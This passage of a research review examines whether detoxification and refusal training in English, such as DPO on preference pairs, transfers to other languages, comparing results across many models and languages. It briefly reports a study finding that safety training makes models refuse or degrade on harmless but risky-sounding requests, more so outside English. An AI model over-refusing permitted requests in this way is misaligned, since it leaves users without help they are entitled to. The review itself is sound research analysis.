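Evidence of such similarity has since come from other models. In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) searched versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Aya for neurons that are active mainly on aggressive text, and kept those that qualified in all seven languages they studied. Damping these neurons while steering the residual stream towards harmless text made the answers less harmful in those languages, and also in Arabic, Korean, Portuguese and Russian, which were not used to select the neurons. But the steering may account for much of this reduction in harm. The "aggressive" texts were harmful questions machine-translated from English, which are quite different from insults and threats, and the experiment did not involve DPO.

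In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied how two models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, represent toxic text. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each residual-stream vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. For each of 13 languages, they looked for features that were active much more often in 2,000 toxic texts than in 2,000 clean ones. They then selected up to ten features and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active.

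The best version of this rule had an F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, above 0.90 in English. Calling every text toxic would have scored 0.67, because half of the test texts were toxic. The features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The larger model did better overall.

This tests the recognition of toxic text, so it supports the idea that models detect toxicity similarly across languages, but it cannot show that the same features make a model write toxic text. When the Qwen Team selected features separately in each language, the features overlapped most in the middle layers and among European languages, and much less between more distant languages.

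## Which languages benefit less, and what the training costs

Training on English preference pairs made mGPT much less toxic in Spanish and German, but helped less in Hindi and Korean. A later study found similar differences between languages in newer models. It also found that the training made one model more likely to continue a text in the wrong language, a drawback Li and colleagues had not measured. English-only training in a related task, refusing harmful requests, can also leave speakers of some languages less protected than others.

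### Uneven gains in the 2024 experiment

In mGPT, expected maximum toxicity (EMT) fell by the largest percentage in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, Dutch, Swedish and German, which are all Romance or Germanic languages. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues argued that how much a language benefits depends on how similar the model's representations of it are to those of English.

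They tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic RTP-LX prompts that exist in every language and recorded mGPT's vector for each prompt at each layer. For a Korean prompt, for example, they picked the English prompt with the most similar vector and counted a success if it was the translation. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. They averaged the accuracy over all layers and compared it with the percentage drop in EMT for each language.

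The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for the smaller and larger BLOOM, and 0.78 for Llama 2. No correlation was reported for Llama 3 or Aya-23. A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

The correlation of 0.73 is a rough estimate because it is based on only 16 languages besides English. If those languages were independent data points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.90, but they are not independent. The seven Romance and Germanic languages cluster at high accuracy and large drops in toxicity, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between them and the other languages.

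The cause of these differences is also hard to identify, because similarity of representation, relatedness to English and the amount of training text vary together. The four languages that gained least are also the four with the least text in mGPT's training data. Relatedness does not seem to explain all of the differences, since Czech is an Indo-European language written in Latin script and still gained little. But a model trained on little Czech text will probably also represent Czech less like English, so scarce data may reduce the gain by making the representations less similar.

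### The same English pairs in newer models

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same English pairs on instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. They started with seven models and dropped three that often continued prompts in the wrong language even before detoxification. The worst of these, Llama 3 8B Instruct, continued non-English prompts in the same language only 15% of the time.

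They trained the other four with QLoRA and measured EMT on RTP-LX prompts in the same 16 non-English languages. For comparison, they used supervised finetuning (SFT) on two kinds of harmless English text: the preferred continuations from the same pairs, and about 95,000 non-toxic comments from news websites.

| Model | EMT before | After DPO | After SFT on preferred continuations | After SFT on non-toxic comments |
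|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.576 | 0.570 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.284 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.442 | 0.571 | 0.559 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.341 | 0.566 | 0.571 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's starting score as 0.481.)

DPO lowered toxicity in all four models, by 37% to 41% in three but only 11% in Gemma. The Aya 23 result nearly replicates that of Li and colleagues, who cut the model's EMT by 46% with up to 20 passes through the data instead of one.

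SFT made every model more toxic, even when it used the same texts that DPO treats as preferred. DPO's benefit here therefore does not come from imitating harmless text, and the rejected examples seem to be essential. This makes sense because harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences don't show a model what to avoid after an insult. The comparison is imperfect, since the SFT runs used a learning rate 30 times higher and had no reference model to keep them near their starting point. SFT may also have weakened any restraint the models had learned during instruction tuning. Training on non-toxic documents did reduce toxicity in Gehman and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, which had not been instruction-tuned.

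One of the researchers and an outside annotator read the continuations that had been most and least toxic before training, in English and two other languages. In the least toxic ones, the models often treated the prompt as a quotation or a headline. After DPO, they did this with the worst prompts too, sometimes quoting an imagined suspect or victim. mGPT did much the same with the Spanish death threat.

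### Wrong-language text, fluency and variety

To measure language consistency, Neplenbroek and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmless sentences per language, such as "The door was already open", and let it continue each one for up to 100 tokens. A continuation counted as consistent only if a language detector classified every sentence as being in the prompt's language. Before training, the four models were consistent in 72% to 83% of non-English continuations.

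DPO reduced the share of continuations written in the prompt's language for Llama 3.1, but not for the two Aya models. In one example, Llama 3.1 stopped continuing a German prompt with abuse, but it also stopped writing in German. For a German speaker, this is a different kind of failure, which toxicity scores don't measure.

The switch in language could also have distorted the toxicity results. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the language of the prompt, so a model that switches to English more often has fewer than 25 chances to produce a toxic one. When they scored all continuations regardless of language, Llama 3.1's EMT still fell from 0.551 to 0.367, so most of its improvement is real.

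The Aya models kept writing in the right language but became less fluent, as measured by perplexity. Unlike Li and colleagues, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured perplexity after harmless prompts and compared only continuations that were in the right language both before and after training. Avoiding toxicity therefore cannot fully explain the loss of fluency.

Diversity fell for most models in the 2024 study by Li and colleagues but rose in the later study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, which measured it differently. Li and colleagues counted distinct tokens and token sequences, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the share of a continuation's distinct words that do not appear in its prompt. If a model stops repeating its prompts and begins every continuation with the same news phrase, diversity falls by the 2024 definition and rises by the later one. The later result may therefore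 mean only that the models copied less from the prompt.

### What predicts how much a language gains

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested which properties of a language predict its drop in toxicity. They used the average cosine similarity between the vectors of sentences and their translations, rather than the retrieval test. This is a looser measure, because a sentence and its translation can have similar vectors even if some unrelated sentence is closer still.

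The main alternative predictor was the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl serves as a stand-in because the models' developers have not published their full training data. The correlations below are with the change in toxicity, so a negative correlation means that toxicity tended to fall more in languages with higher values.

| Model | Sentence similarity to English | Share of web data |
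|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Aya 23 8B | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that sentence similarity predicts transfer only in the two Gemma models. In Aya Expanse, the languages most similar to English tended to gain least. The researchers also conclude that the amount of web data in a language predicts transfer in all but the Aya models. This exception is understandable, because Cohere deliberately trained the Aya models on 23 languages, so the web is a poor guide to their training data. Similarity in language family, geography or syntax did not significantly predict the gains in any model.

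The evidence for web data is weaker than this summary makes it seem. With one data point for each of the 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the paper's 1% threshold. None of the correlations with web data is that strong, so the reported significance must come from more than 16 data points. Still, the correlation is negative in all four Gemma and Llama models, which is some evidence that the amount of data matters.

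Individual languages don't always fit these patterns. Dutch gained a lot in mGPT but relatively little in the newer models. Neplenbroek and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to limited training data, but Swedish, which has less text on the web than Dutch, gained more. Neither predictor is good enough to replace testing a model in the language concerned.

### Whether to train in each language

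Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend detoxifying a model in the language people will use it in, especially if that language is rare in the training data. Their experiments show what English training fails to do, but they trained only on English, so they did not measure how much better training in that language would be.

The data is also hardest to get in the languages where it would help most. But DPO pairs may be easier to get than the polite rewrites that Dementieva and colleagues collected, because nobody has to write them by hand. Lee and colleagues' method needs only a language model and a toxicity classifier, so it could work in any language with enough labeled comments to train the classifier.

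*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifty studies, including some that describe other ways to reduce the cost. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translations of preference data worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. For Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, one team combined SFT with a preference method suited to cases where pairs are hard to collect, and reports 99% less toxicity. However, the developers of a content filter for Singapore found that naively translated training data made the filter worse.

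Training on English pairs already reduces toxicity a lot in languages like Spanish and German, so the extra gain from native-language data may not justify collecting it. The case for native data is stronger in Hindi or Korean, and when a model starts to switch languages after English training.

### Other ways to transfer detoxification

Supervised finetuning gave mixed results in another study too. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (*Breaking mBad!*, 2025) finetuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then had them complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Before training, Aya Expanse had an average toxicity of 23.05 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training in Spanish lowered it by 10.4 points and training in German by 9.3, but training in English raised it by 2.0. English training lowered toxicity slightly in Spanish and German but raised it by 12.9 points in Russian.

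The text reports a 2.34-point reduction from English training, but the results table lists that figure for Arabic. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that training in Indo-European languages works better than training in others. But Hindi is Indo-European, and training in it raised Aya Expanse's toxicity more than training in any other language did. Each language had only 300 sentences, so the results may depend heavily on which sentences were used.

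Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to correct its response to one specific input, instead of training the model on a large dataset. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited six models in English and tested them in eight other languages. The improvement mostly did not carry over. The main exception was Qwen2-7B with one of the two editing methods.

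Dong and colleagues also found that after strong edits, Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the word "Car" over and over. Automatic classifiers rated this text as safe, so the researchers counted repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones. Their experiments used harmful requests that the model should refuse, which is a different task from continuing a text.

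### Refusing harmful requests

A model trained to continue text without toxicity only has to make abusive words less likely. It doesn't have to judge the user's intent, and a polite continuation containing dangerous advice would still count as a success. Refusal requires the model to recognize a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-sounding question and decline to help, preferably in the user's language.

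Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, also used DPO to test how far refusals carry over from English. They started with two versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer reliably refused, and trained them on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. One training set had 2,889 English pairs, and another had the same number in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still led to a harmful answer. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

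| Model and languages tested | Before training | English pairs only | Pairs in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, six high-resource languages | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 8B, six lower-resource languages | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 70B, six high-resource languages | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 70B, six lower-resource languages | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training does not ensure safety in other languages. The 70B model's results support this, because it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. But most of the effect carried over to other languages. The multilingual set was also 12 times as large, so some of its advantage may come from the extra pairs rather than the extra languages. Both models had learned to refuse before someone removed that behavior, so the English pairs may have partly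 restored it.

In the 8B model, English-only training did better than multilingual training in the lower-resource languages. It also made the model answer in the wrong language much more often. Language consistency fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still counts as safe, so this model's low rate of harmful answers does not mean it served Slovak speakers well. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language.

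On the toxicity prompts in RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts, training on any of the sets reduced harmful responses from roughly 20% to below 5%, with minor differences between the sets. So in the same experiment, English-only training was about as good as multilingual training on toxicity prompts, but not on harmful requests to the larger model.

Other results also suggest that refusal training needs to cover more than the major languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training only on high-resource languages consistently did worse than training that included other languages. After high-resource-only training, Qwen3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 23% of the prompts in one multilingual test. Safety training can also make a model less useful on harmless requests that merely sound risky. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without such training in English and five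 other languages. In most of the other languages, the models lost more usefulness than in English, and in many cases they also gained less protection.

The gap may be wider in African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measured how a model's internal vectors differ between harmful and harmless requests in English, and how much of that difference reappears in each of the four languages. In most cases less than 10% reappeared, although Llama retained about 27% in Swahili. Rewriting the requests to fit local culture changed the vectors much less than switching from English did.

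This measures internal vectors, not answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would comply. It also can't show whether a model understands a Twi request but fails to connect it with refusal, or barely understands Twi.

### Untested languages and local insults

No comparable evidence shows whether English DPO reduces toxic continuations in Twi or Hausa, because both main studies used only languages that Perspective API supports. Often, prompts are available but a classifier is not. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that RTP-LX covers 28 languages. Eleven of them were tested in neither study. Native speakers could rate a sample of continuations in those languages before and after training.

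The effect on insults specific to one culture is also unknown, even in the 17 languages. Researchers could start by reporting results for RTP-LX's handwritten prompts separately from those for the translated ones. Dan and colleagues warn that detoxification can also go too far and suppress dialects and reclaimed slurs.
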